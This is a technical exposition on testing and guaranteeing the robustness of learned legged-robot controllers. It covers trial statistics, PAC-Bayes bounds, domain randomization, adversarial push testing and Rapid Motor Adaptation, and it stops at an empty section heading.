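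Comparing two controllers takes far more trials. According to *Physical AI*, about 356 independent trials of each policy are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) asks researchers to report the number of trials along with the percentage. Four successes in five trials and 80 in 100 are both 80 percent, but the lower bound on the true success rate is 34 percent for the first and about 72 percent for the second.

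All these figures assume that the trials are independent and that their conditions are drawn from the same distribution. This is easy to arrange in simulation. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the Clopper–Pearson method to bound a policy's failure rate, draws a new starting state and new noise for every run. *Physical AI* warns that the results of real trials can depend on one another when the trials share a set-up or an operator, or when the robot runs continuously. For example, if a motor warms up over an afternoon of twenty trials, the later trials test a warm motor rather than a cold one.

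Vincent and colleagues also warn against running trials until enough of them succeed. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of five successes in a row. If a team repeats the five-trial test twenty times, it has a 47 percent chance of at least one perfect result. Publishing only that result would falsely suggest a success rate of at least 55 percent. To prevent this, Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. Stopping early is legitimate if the statistical method allows for it. *Physical AI* describes one such method, which reduces the number of trials needed to compare two policies by up to 32 percent.

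A bound also applies directly only to the policy that produced the results. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains why a probabilistic threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. The new policy takes the system through different states, so the threshold needs a correction for how much the two policies can differ. If a robot keeps learning during a test, twenty successes may come from twenty slightly different policies. A controller with frozen weights and a memory is easier to test, if testers reset the memory before each trial.

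Running more trials does not extend the result to conditions the trials left out. For example, a thousand runs on dry concrete give no bound on the failure rate on oil.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for trained policies

The calculation for small tests requires trials that were not used in training. If designers try many policies in 100 simulated environments and keep the one with the best score, part of its score may be due to luck. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") correct for this, so designers can use the same environments for both training and certification.

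Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply the idea to robots. An environment, in their sense, is everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as obstacles or gusts of wind. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at any training environment, the designers choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior.
2. They obtain *N* environments, drawn independently from a distribution D that they don't need to know.
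3. They score policies in these environments with a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
4. They choose a new distribution P that favours the better policies. At work, the robot picks its policy at random from P.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments, the following then holds:

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N) ]

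KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from the prior P₀. It is zero if the two are equal. If the prior gives 50 policies equal weight and the designers choose one, it is ln 50, or about 3.9. The safety margin grows as training narrows the choice. For one policy chosen from those 50 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.24 with 100 environments and 0.026 with 10,000.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders without a collision. They considered 50 steering policies and calculated the guaranteed success rate with a tighter version of the formula. With 100 training environments, they could guarantee, with probability 0.99, a success rate of at least 82.2 percent. In 100,000 new environments, the robot succeeded about 91.3 percent of the time, which is above the guaranteed rate.

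They also trained policies for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 percent. The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result agrees with the guarantee but only weakly confirms it, since it is also compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent. The guarantee applies to new environments in the simulator, so it does not account for any differences between the simulator and the real world.

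Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, extended the method to a walking robot, the Minitaur quadruped, again in simulation. The robot had ten seconds to cross six metres of uneven ground with slopes of up to 35 degrees. With 4,000 training terrains, the bound on the average cost was 20.73 percent, with probability 0.99. The cost is the share of the six metres that the robot fails to cover, so the bound guarantees an average distance of about 4.8 metres. Veer and Majumdar interpret it as crossing 79.27 percent of unseen terrains on average, but the robot could reach the same average distance by finishing most courses and failing at the start of the others, or by stopping short of the line on all of them. An operator who needs completed crossings would want a bound on how often the robot finishes.

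Like Spot's average time between falls, such a bound can also hide rare dangers. If one environment in a hundred has oil on the floor and the robot always falls there, these falls add only one percentage point to the failure rate.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the basic inequality assumes bounded costs and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each complete run as one data point with a cost between 0 and 1, but they still need independently drawn environments. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, also stresses that such a guarantee depends on how the data were generated. Veer and Majumdar say that their guarantee does not cover, for example, wind gusts that are missing from the training data.

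### When conditions at work differ from those in training

Two extensions allow training and work conditions to come from different distributions, but limit how much the distributions may differ.

Majumdar and colleagues again use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time to measure how much the environments in deployment differ from those in training. In their test, the obstacles in deployment were on average 11 centimetres larger in radius than those in training, a divergence of 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, they could guarantee a success rate of 80.3 percent for any shift with at most that divergence. The robot's estimated success rate under the actual shift was 91.8 percent. For environments from the original distribution, the guarantee from 5,000 examples was 93 percent, so allowing for the shift lowered it by almost 13 points. The drop is large because the guarantee must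 hold even if the environments that become more common are exactly those in which the robot fails.

With a divergence of 0.0819, a condition that occurs in 1 percent of training environments could occur in about 7 percent of deployment environments. A condition that occurs in deployment but never in training would make the divergence infinite, so this extension covers changes in how often anticipated disturbances occur but can't cover unspecified ones.

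Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use a measure that does allow new conditions. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one would have to change the disturbances in training to turn them into those at work. If one push in ten is 20 newtons stronger than in training and the rest are the same, the distance is at most 2 newtons, even if nobody simulated pushes of that strength. The guarantee then adds a penalty:

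penalty = ρ × L

Here ρ is the largest distance the guarantee allows for, and L is the most the cost can rise per unit of disturbance under the chosen controller. A controller that reacts less sharply to disturbances has a smaller L and so a better guarantee. In a numerical example with a simple linear system over ten steps, Herceg and Antunes shifted the disturbances by no more than ρ. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound failed at every training set size they tried, while the extended bound held.

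This is harder to apply to a walking robot, because the method needs a cost that rises gradually with the disturbance, and a fall is abrupt. If the robot stays standing after a 60-newton push but falls after a slightly stronger one, a cost of 0 for standing and 1 for falling has no finite L. Designers could use a smoother cost, such as how far the trunk tilts, but the guarantee would then be about average tilt. They would also have to choose ρ before they know what disturbances the robot will face in use, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real shift is larger than ρ.

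## Training a controller on randomized simulations

Domain randomization, which varies quantities such as load and friction at random during training, is the usual way to make a learned walking controller robust. A theorem about how well the resulting policy performs assumes that the real robot matches one of the simulated ones. In experiments, a policy can pass a thousand random push tests and still fall every time when a program chooses the pushes.

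### From ranges to a finished policy

Han and colleagues trained their controller for the Lite3 quadruped with these ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass added to the trunk | −1 to 3 kg |
| Centre of mass, shift along the body | −50 to 10 mm |
| Centre of mass, sideways shift | −30 to 30 mm |
| Centre of mass, vertical shift | −30 to 30 mm |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |
| Kp (spring constant in the torque rule) | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |
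| Kd (damping constant in the torque rule) | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |
| Friction coefficient | 0.1 to 1.25 |

For the A1, whose Kp is 55, the Kp factor would vary Kp between 44 and 66. A knee that needs 11 newton-metres would come to rest 0.25 radians short of its target at the lowest Kp and 0.17 radians short at the highest. A policy that trains on the whole range has to keep the robot up at either extreme.

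Training then runs as follows:

1. The program starts many simulated robots, 4,096 in this case, and draws a set of values for each.
2. One policy controls all of them for a short time, while the program records sensor readings, commands and rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights. Han and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy.
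4. When a simulated robot falls or its run ends, the program starts a new run. In the standard method, it also draws new values.
5. The program repeats this cycle, 15,000 times for the Lite3. The engineers then freeze the weights and copy the policy to the real robot.

Randomization only partly explains how the Lite3 carried 11.5 kilograms, because its controller also estimates and corrects for disturbance torques. In simulation with an 11-kilogram load and a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the typical velocity error was 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.48 for a policy without the torque correction.

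Many design sets are longer. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which trains a legged robot to explore mazes, also randomizes foot size, joint friction, gravity and the softness of the ground. It adds noise to the sensor readings, delays the terrain measurements by up to 60 milliseconds, and applies pushes of up to 0.3 metres per second to the robot.

Designers often extend the list of anticipated disturbances after a failure. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid that learned from human motion data walked well in simulation, but in reality it often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The designers then added rough terrain to the training, with a random height for every point on a 10-centimetre grid. They added it only in the second half, so that the robot could first learn the style of the human movements on flat ground.

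In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) replaced most of the list with random torques on the joints, and did not randomize mass or friction. Half of the simulated robots received a new random torque at every step of the torque rule, and the others received a constant one for a whole run. A constant torque can imitate a payload because both shift a joint's resting angle. Policies trained this way walked outdoors on both the A1 and the larger ANYmal C, and coped with payloads of up to 42 percent of the robot's weight. But a buyer can't translate a range of torques directly into a permitted payload, so someone has to measure the limit.

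### The average and the worst case

Let J(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average:

maximize over π: the average of J(π, ξ) for ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Robust control looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

maximize over π: the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in the design set

Adversarial training approximates this second objective for neural networks. While the policy trains, a second program, the adversary, chooses disturbances that make the policy perform badly.

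The average and worst-case objectives can favour different gaits. Suppose a fast gait scores 100 on a dry floor but falls on an oily one and scores 0, while a careful gait scores 90 on both. If one training floor in a hundred is oily, the fast gait averages 99 and the careful one 90, so domain randomization favours the fast gait. The worst-case objective favours the careful gait because its lowest score is 90, compared with 0 for the fast gait.

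Which gait training favors also depends on the penalty for falling. If a fall scored −1,000 instead of 0, the fast gait's average would drop to 89 and the careful gait would score better on both objectives. The reward formula affects how rare a danger must be before training produces a controller unprepared for it, so a buyer should ask about the formula as well as the ranges.

In classical control theory, minimizing the average cost can be a much stricter requirement. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems whose cost has no upper limit. A controller that fails to stabilize even a small share of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost, so minimizing the average means stabilizing practically all of them. A walking robot's reward usually doesn't force this, because a fall reduces it by only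 a finite amount.

Some objectives fall between the two extremes. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.05 in the floor example, the worst 5 percent of the fast gait's runs are the 1 percent on oil and another 4 percent on dry floors, so it scores 80, below the careful gait's 90. With α = 0.25, the fast gait scores 96 and is the better choice.

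*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compares five policies trained with α from 0.05 to 0.75, where a smaller α puts more weight on bad outcomes, and a sixth trained on the ordinary average. It tests them in eight conditions outside the training distribution. Policies with a small α did better under drifting velocity readings, a command delay of 0.05 seconds, rough ground and pushes. With the drifting readings and the delay, the policy with α = 0.05 scored nearly twice as high as the average-trained policy. However, the average-trained policy was best on slopes and with altered motor gains, the two conditions closest to training. Putting more weight on bad outcomes therefore helped most where conditions differed most from training, and somewhat reduced performance where they were similar.

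### Why wide ranges produce cautious gaits

A wider friction range can make training favour the careful gait even if the objective is the average. Suppose the fast gait slips whenever the friction coefficient is below 0.25. If the program draws friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1.25, about 5 percent of the floors are too slippery, and the fast gait averages 95, which is higher than the careful gait's average. If the range starts at 0.1, as it does for the Lite3, 13 percent are too slippery, and the fast gait's average drops to 87, below that of the careful gait. A policy that cannot detect the floor's friction will then walk carefully on dry concrete too.

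Campanaro and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in early experiments. When they applied random forces of more than 5 newtons to the trunk of the simulated ANYmal C, training produced pronking, a gait in which the robot jumps with all four legs at once. Five newtons is only about 1 percent of the 50-kilogram robot's weight. The gait resisted pushes well, but it wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real machine, so they applied random torques only to the joints.

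For linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues derive an upper bound on the extra control cost of randomizing over wider ranges. The bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampling distribution, so doubling the width of every range quadruples this term. Collecting more data does not reduce it unless the designers also narrow the ranges. The result holds only for fairly narrow distributions, so it doesn't cover a sudden change to a different gait such as pronking.

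### A robot that did not need randomization

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for the Laikago, an earlier Unitree quadruped, without randomizing any physical quantities. The policies worked directly on the real robot, although another group had failed to transfer similar gaits to a Laikago without further adaptation. While trotting, the robot carried 10 kilograms, tolerated a 16-millisecond delay, and went up a 4-degree slope and down a 6-degree one.

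These tests were modest. The robot passed if it stayed balanced for more than ten seconds, and to avoid damage, Xie and colleagues tested only one policy per gait on the hardware. In the pacing gait, where the two legs on one side swing together, the real robot carried 8 kilograms, compared with about 20 in simulation. A reality gap therefore remained, but the policies had enough margin to work despite it.

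Giving the policies an estimate of the trunk's velocity and using a soft Kp of 40 in the torque rule mattered more than randomization. Without the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. With a Kp of 160, the trotting robot moved stiffly and had trouble whenever a foot landed earlier or later than expected. Both kinds of policy failed on the real robot, with or without randomization.

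Randomization reduced robustness in some tests. In simulation, the pacing policies without the velocity estimate could carry about 18 kilograms when trained without randomization, but only about 9 when trained with randomized mass, inertia, Kp and delay. Randomization raised their tolerance for delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the real delay was under 4. It also lowered the top speed of the standard trotting policy from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

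Randomization clearly helped with only one quantity, delay. The standard policy failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only the quantities that matter, such as those in which the simulator is badly wrong, and using tests in simulation to identify them.

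Randomization has had mixed results on other machines. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a walking robot crossed uneven ground in a facility that imitates the lunar surface. It did well under a policy trained without randomization and under one trained on random slopes, but sometimes fell under one trained on random friction. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found that policies trained without randomization survived about as well as others in simulation, but caused strong vibrations and instant falls on the real bicycle.

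Whether a robot needs randomization therefore depends on the robot, its motors and the quality of its simulator. A long list of randomized ranges is weak evidence of robustness, and a robot trained without randomization isn't necessarily fragile. Xie and colleagues expected the gap between simulation and reality to be larger for running and jumping.

### A theorem about the average

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved a limit on how much reward a randomized policy can lose on the real system, even though it trains without any real data. They define the gap as the total reward of the best possible policy for the real system minus that of the randomized policy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

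- The simulator can produce *M* different systems, and the real one is exactly one of them.
- The system stays the same throughout a run of *H* steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.
- The controller can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average, if it acts well.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average reward among all policies that can use the whole history of the run.

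Under these assumptions:

gap ≤ constant × D × √(M³ × H × ln(MH))

The gap grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so the average gap per step approaches zero in long runs. Chen and colleagues derive this regret guarantee from known methods for bounding regret. They also prove that for some sets of simulators every policy has a gap of at least a constant times √(DMH), so no method can avoid square-root growth in general. If the simulators differ clearly enough to tell apart, the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of *H*.

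The proof first bounds the randomized policy's loss on the real system. Suppose some reference policy loses at most *C* in each of the *M* systems, compared with the best policy for that system. The randomized policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most *C*. Losses can't be negative, and the program draws the real system with probability 1/*M*, so the loss there is at most *M* × *C*, even if all of the randomized policy's loss falls on that system. The rest of the proof constructs a reference policy with a small *C*.

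The formula guarantees little for a walking robot. Suppose there are only 10 candidate systems, *D* is 50 steps (one second at 50 cycles a second) and the unknown constant is 1. No policy can lose more than *H*, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below *H*, which takes about 50 million steps, or 12 days of continuous walking. With 100 candidates, it takes about 47 years. Dividing each of the Lite3's eight ranges into just ten levels would give 100 million candidates.

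Parameter ranges are continuous in practice, so Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for infinitely many simulators. It requires that systems close to the real one give similar results, and that the program has a positive chance of drawing such a system. The bound gets weaker as that chance gets smaller.

#### Why the policy needs memory

A policy without memory must respond the same way to a given sensor reading, whichever system it is in. In the floor example, the careful gait loses 10 percent of the possible reward on dry concrete for as long as the robot walks. A policy with memory can detect how much the feet slip and then switch to the fast gait. The reward lost during detection is lost only once, so it becomes small when averaged over a long run.

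One of Chen and colleagues' reference policies first tries the actions that best distinguish the candidate systems. It then eliminates the candidates that do not fit what happens and follows the best policy for the one that remains. The policy trained on randomized simulations need not work this way, but on average it does at least as well.

The theorem thus requires both randomization, so that the policy trains on the full range of systems, and memory, so that it can adjust to the one it is in. It does not cover the many robot policies that have a memory of only a few readings, or none.

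#### What the assumptions leave out

The first assumption restricts the theorem to anticipated disturbances. If the robot loses a leg and none of the simulated robots is missing one, the real system is no longer one of the *M* candidates, and the theorem does not bound the loss. Strictly speaking, the simulation gap breaks the assumption too.

The assumption about *D* is just as important because it excludes failures from which the robot cannot recover, such as breaking a leg or dropping off a platform. A robot that can stand up again after a fall may satisfy it. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to *H*, the worst possible rate.

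The system with a weak motor shows why. The error starts at 0.8, each step multiplies it by *a*, and the motor can add a correction between −2 and 2. Suppose *a* is either 3 or −3, and the simulator includes both. To keep the error within the recoverable limit of 1, the first correction must be below −1.4 if *a* = 3 and above 1.4 if *a* = −3. No correction meets both conditions, so any policy fails in at least one of the two cases, even though it has a perfect memory and the real system is one of those simulated.

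### Fitting the ranges to the real robot

One way to strengthen the bound is to draw the real system more often. Fickinger and colleagues do this by searching for the normal distribution over simulator settings that makes recordings from the real system most likely. As the centre of this distribution converges to the true settings, its spread shrinks to zero.

With enough data, more than half of the draws land within any chosen distance of the truth. If the list of candidates is finite, the program eventually draws the real system more than half the time. The factor *M* in the argument about average loss then falls below 2. With 100 candidates and a reference policy that loses at most 5 points in each, the limit on the real loss falls from 500 points to 10.

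The fit depends on which situations were recorded. If two settings predict the same readings in all of them, the data cannot separate the two, and the fit converges only to the set of settings that match the data. Recordings of a standing robot, for example, might fit a payload and weak motors equally well. If none of the simulators matches the real system, the fit still converges to the settings that best explain the data, but a policy trained on them may work poorly on the real robot.

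A good fit to the recordings also narrows the design set. If the spread shrinks to zero, training uses a single simulated robot and is no longer randomized. A narrow set suits a robot whose condition stays as it was during the recordings, but a 5-kilogram load added later would put the robot outside the fitted distribution. Designers who fit the ranges to data therefore still need separate ranges for loads, wear and weather that the recordings do not include.

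When the unknown quantities stay fixed, Fujinami and colleagues set the width by drawing settings uniformly from the region that the data have not yet ruled out, which shrinks as data arrive. For linear systems, they prove that the extra cost falls in proportion to 1/*N* for *N* experiments, which is the best possible rate.

Fujinami and colleagues also compare randomization with a worst-case controller for the same region. The worst-case controller's extra cost also falls in proportion to 1/*N*, but their upper bound on it can be much higher. If there are ten unknown parameters and only one affects the controller's performance, the bound is about ten times as high, up to constants. With little data, the worst-case controller can do better, because it can stabilize a system that hasn't yet been measured accurately. This favours worst-case design for a new robot and randomization for a well-measured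 one. However, the proofs cover only linear systems, and Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that the difference between the bounds is unavoidable.

### Pushes chosen by an adversary

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested how much random trials miss. In simulation, an ANYmal quadruped walked forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. Its simple policy had no camera and no training against pushes. Four standard tests pushed the trunk with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis:

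- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a single random shove lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. Shi and colleagues then trained a second neural network as an adversary to choose the pushes from moment to moment within the same force limit, and the robot fell every time.

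The lower bound of 99.7 percent on the success rate still holds for pushes drawn at random in the same way, but it doesn't cover the adversary's pushes, which come from a different distribution. If it takes ten well-aimed pushes in a row to topple the robot, and each random push has a one in four chance of going the right way, random testing would produce such a sequence about once in a million attempts.

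The result does not show that an inspection robot will fall often, since nobody follows one around to push it at the worst moments. But a fleet meets many more situations than a test does. If each of 2,000 robots had a one-in-a-million chance every minute of meeting a sequence of disturbances that made it fall, one of them would fall about every eight hours.

#### A stronger policy

The second target was a policy that the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition for robots in caves, tunnels and other underground spaces. The policy used terrain measurements and had a memory, and it rarely failed in the field. The adversary could add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation. It could also change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second, but only at a limited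 rate.

This was enough to topple the robot on flat ground in simulation. To avoid damage, Shi and colleagues stopped the real robot just before it fell too. When they limited the orientation errors to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality. The margin is small, because they measured natural errors of almost 3 degrees while a robot walked on a flat indoor floor.

In simulation, the adversary could topple the robot by combining any two of orientation errors, altered commands and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, but not by using only one of them. An acceptance test that checks each disturbance separately could therefore pass a controller that fails when two small ones coincide.

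Shi and colleagues then retrained the policy in simulation, giving each robot a 5 percent chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. A newly trained adversary could not topple the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed up with these errors while an operator pushed it. The retrained policy kept walking on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost its balance.

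Despite the extra robustness, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second across four kinds of terrain. Shi and colleagues warn, however, that exposing too many of the simulated robots to the adversary can make a policy overcautious.

Ordinary domain randomization gave only partial protection against adversarial pushes. A robot whose policy was trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, changing five times a second, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without pushes, but it still fell when an adversary chose pushes within the same limit. Those pushes were within the design set's size limit, but training had almost never produced them in that order. Further training against an adversary raised the force needed to topple the robot.

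Controllers without neural networks can have this weakness too. In simulation, Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary that toppled an A1 running an open-source MPC controller by altering its commands and orientation readings.

#### A hundred volunteers

Engineers often look for weaknesses by pushing a robot by hand. To see how well people do this, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot running the simple policy. Each had five minutes and could use joysticks to push the trunk with up to 100 newtons per axis and to change the sideways and turning commands.

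Only three volunteers succeeded, and their successful attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to knock the robot over. The adversary took 1.4 seconds, even though for this comparison it had no joint readings and could act only five times a second. The volunteers had little practice, so a specialist with a week to prepare might do better. Still, a supplier's assurance that experienced staff tried hard to knock the robot over is weak evidence that the robot is robust.

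### Worst-case training since 2024

Several later projects include an adversary in training from the start or add one to an existing policy. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an adversary in training for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They argue that if an adversary interferes constantly, much of the interference is wasted on moments when the robot is stable, and the policy can learn to recognize the interference and become defensive in general without correcting its real weaknesses. Their adversary therefore interferes only at a few moments when the robot is vulnerable. They report that this made the real G1 more robust on difficult terrain and when copying agile whole-body movements.

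*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) compares policies with and without adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the policy's success rate fell to 12 percent at the highest level of command noise. The adversarially trained policy did much better and also kept its balance under a wider range of constant forces, especially forward ones.

The full worst-case problem is hard to solve because the policy and the adversary change at the same time. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a moving obstacle as an opponent of a quadruped's navigation program and limits how well the opponent plays. This makes training easier, but training no longer targets the true worst case.

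Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem in the usual set-up, where the adversary's gain is the policy's loss. The adversary may stop improving, and the policy then becomes good at resisting a weak opponent. Adversarial training therefore does not provide the worst-case guarantee its objective suggests unless someone can prove that the adversary always finds the most harmful disturbance.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

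An adversary may fail to topple a robot because the robot is safe or because the adversary is poor. Shi and colleagues tried five versions of their adversary's training objective, and only three produced falls. Someone who had tried only one of the other two could have wrongly concluded that the controller was safe.

An adversary also tends to settle on one kind of attack. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a policy with pushes only from roughly the front and back. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining against these pushes made the policy more robust to them, but a second adversary then toppled the robot by pushing it to the right. The first search had missed this weakness, even though it was nearly a mirror image of the one it found.

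A program also cannot try every sequence of pushes. Even with only two possible pushes at each time step, 1.4 seconds of walking allow more than a billion trillion sequences. A proof would have to cover all of them at once by reasoning about the controller's equations.

An adversarial search covers only what the adversary can change. Shi and colleagues did not let their adversary alter the 208 terrain measurements that the competition policy receives, and they note that these are probably vulnerable too. They also state that their method has no theoretical guarantee of finding every weakness.

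If the adversary causes a fall, that is much stronger evidence than if it fails to cause one, because anyone can replay the sequence and check it. A supplier who reports an unsuccessful search should therefore state what the adversary could change, by how much, and how many separately trained adversaries were used. It would also help to run the same search on a policy with a known weakness, like the one trained only on pushes from the front and back. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find any in the policy being tested is only weak evidence that there are none.

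## Controllers that learn in simulation how to adapt

A policy with frozen weights can still adjust its gait to dry concrete or oil if it has a memory, as Chen and colleagues' theorem requires. The best-known history-based method is Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues developed for the A1 quadruped in 2021.

Before RMA, Lee and colleagues trained a quadruped's controller using a "teacher" policy and a "student" policy. According to Ha and colleagues, this 2020 work showed that the quadruped could cross rough terrain better than with conventional optimization-based control. The teacher receives exact information available only in simulation, such as the friction coefficient. The student learns to imitate the teacher from a history of ordinary sensor readings. RMA instead keeps a single policy and trains a separate network to supply the missing information.

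Kumar and colleagues wanted the robot to adapt in less than a second. An earlier method needed 4 to 8 minutes of walking data from each new situation, and a robot that has not yet adapted may fall and break while collecting it. The researchers therefore did all the training in simulation, including teaching the robot how to adapt. This is possible because a joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the floor and the motors.

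### RMA's two training phases

In the first phase, the simulator gives the controller the true conditions as a list of 17 numbers, *e*:

- three for the mass of the payload and its position
- twelve for the strength of each motor
- one for friction
- one for the height of the terrain under the feet

A small network called the encoder, μ, compresses these to eight numbers, *z*. The policy π then receives *z* along with the 30 sensor readings *x* and the previous command:

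z(t) = μ(e(t))

a(t) = π(x(t), a(t−1), z(t))

The output *a* is the set of twelve target angles. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so the encoder keeps whatever information helps the policy earn reward. No one assigns meanings to the eight numbers in *z*. If a payload and weak motors require the same change of gait, the encoder can give both the same *z*, so the robot doesn't need to distinguish between them.

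A real robot has no access to *e*. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module φ, therefore learns to estimate *z* from the last 50 sets of readings and commands, which cover half a second:

ẑ(t) = φ(x(t−50), …, x(t−1), a(t−50), …, a(t−1))

Training minimizes the squared difference between ẑ and *z*, which the simulator can calculate because it has the true conditions. This phase took three hours.

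If the true *z* steered the simulated robot while the program collected these data, the robot would walk well and the module would never train on the stumbles that its own errors cause. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the module's estimates steer the robot from the start, even while those estimates were random, and recorded the true *z* as the correct answer. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) does much the same for a quadruped carrying a payload, because errors in the estimate change the robot's actions and so the states it reaches. In *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026), the remaining errors impaired balance and control of the vehicle, so a further round of training adjusted the policy to the imperfect estimates.

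On the A1, the policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module about 10 times, because processing half a second of history takes more computation. The policy uses the latest estimate, which can be a tenth of a second old. The history also takes time to reflect a sudden change. A tenth of a second after the robot steps onto oil, four-fifths of the history still comes from the dry floor. Until the estimate catches up, the robot depends on whatever robustness the policy has without an accurate estimate.

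Kumar and colleagues show this process in one run over oiled plastic. When the feet began to slip, about two seconds in, two of the eight estimated numbers changed, and they stayed at their new values while the floor remained slippery. The gait returned roughly to its earlier rhythm, with somewhat higher knee torque. Training had included friction coefficients down to 0.05, so a very slippery floor was an anticipated disturbance.

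### How far the tests of RMA went beyond training

Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with several alternatives in simulation. They trained each controller three times and tested every version in 1,000 runs of up to ten seconds.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RMA's policy with the true values supplied | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Robust policy, trained without information about conditions | 62.4% |
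| Policy with an estimate of all 17 numbers | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |

RMA achieved about 80 percent of the improvement over the robust policy that perfect information would have brought. A better estimator alone could have added less than three percentage points to RMA's success rate, and almost a quarter of the runs failed even with perfect information. Estimating all 17 numbers worked worse than estimating eight, which supports the idea that responding correctly to a disturbance matters more than identifying it correctly.

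In the last row, a policy trained with *z* did worse without it than the robust policy, which never had it. An adaptive controller can therefore be worse than a fixed one if its estimate becomes useless.

The test conditions were only slightly outside the training ranges:

| Quantity | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | 0 to 7 kg |
| Motor strength | 90 to 110% | 88 to 122% |
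| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Kp | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |

If the program drew each quantity uniformly and independently, about nine in ten test conditions were outside the training range in at least one quantity, but none was far outside. The design set also included sudden changes, which came on average every 2.5 seconds in training and every second in the test. The 73.5 percent is therefore good evidence that the controller adapts to anticipated disturbances and to others close to them, but it is no evidence of how the controller would handle a broken leg.

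The real trials went beyond the training conditions, but there were few of them. Kumar and colleagues ran each indoor test five times, or only twice if the robot failed badly. The A1 managed a 15-centimetre step down in 80 percent of trials and crossed memory foam and uneven foam every time. With only five trials per test, these results are compatible with true success rates as low as 34 percent for the step and 55 percent for each foam surface. The group also reports a high success rate with loads of up to 12 kilograms, which is the robot's own weight and twice the training maximum. With the adaptation module switched off and a load of more than 8 kilograms, the robot rarely fell but did not move forward.

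Outdoors, the robot succeeded in 70 percent of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail and in 80 percent on a pile of pebbles, although its training had included no stairs or loose ground. It sometimes failed after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs.

These controllers can fail even when disturbances stay within their training ranges. In a 2026 simulation by Dai and colleagues, a biped with RMA completed 70 percent of its walking segments under a heavy load and 94.7 percent on a slippery floor, both within those ranges.

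### LocoFormer and memory across falls

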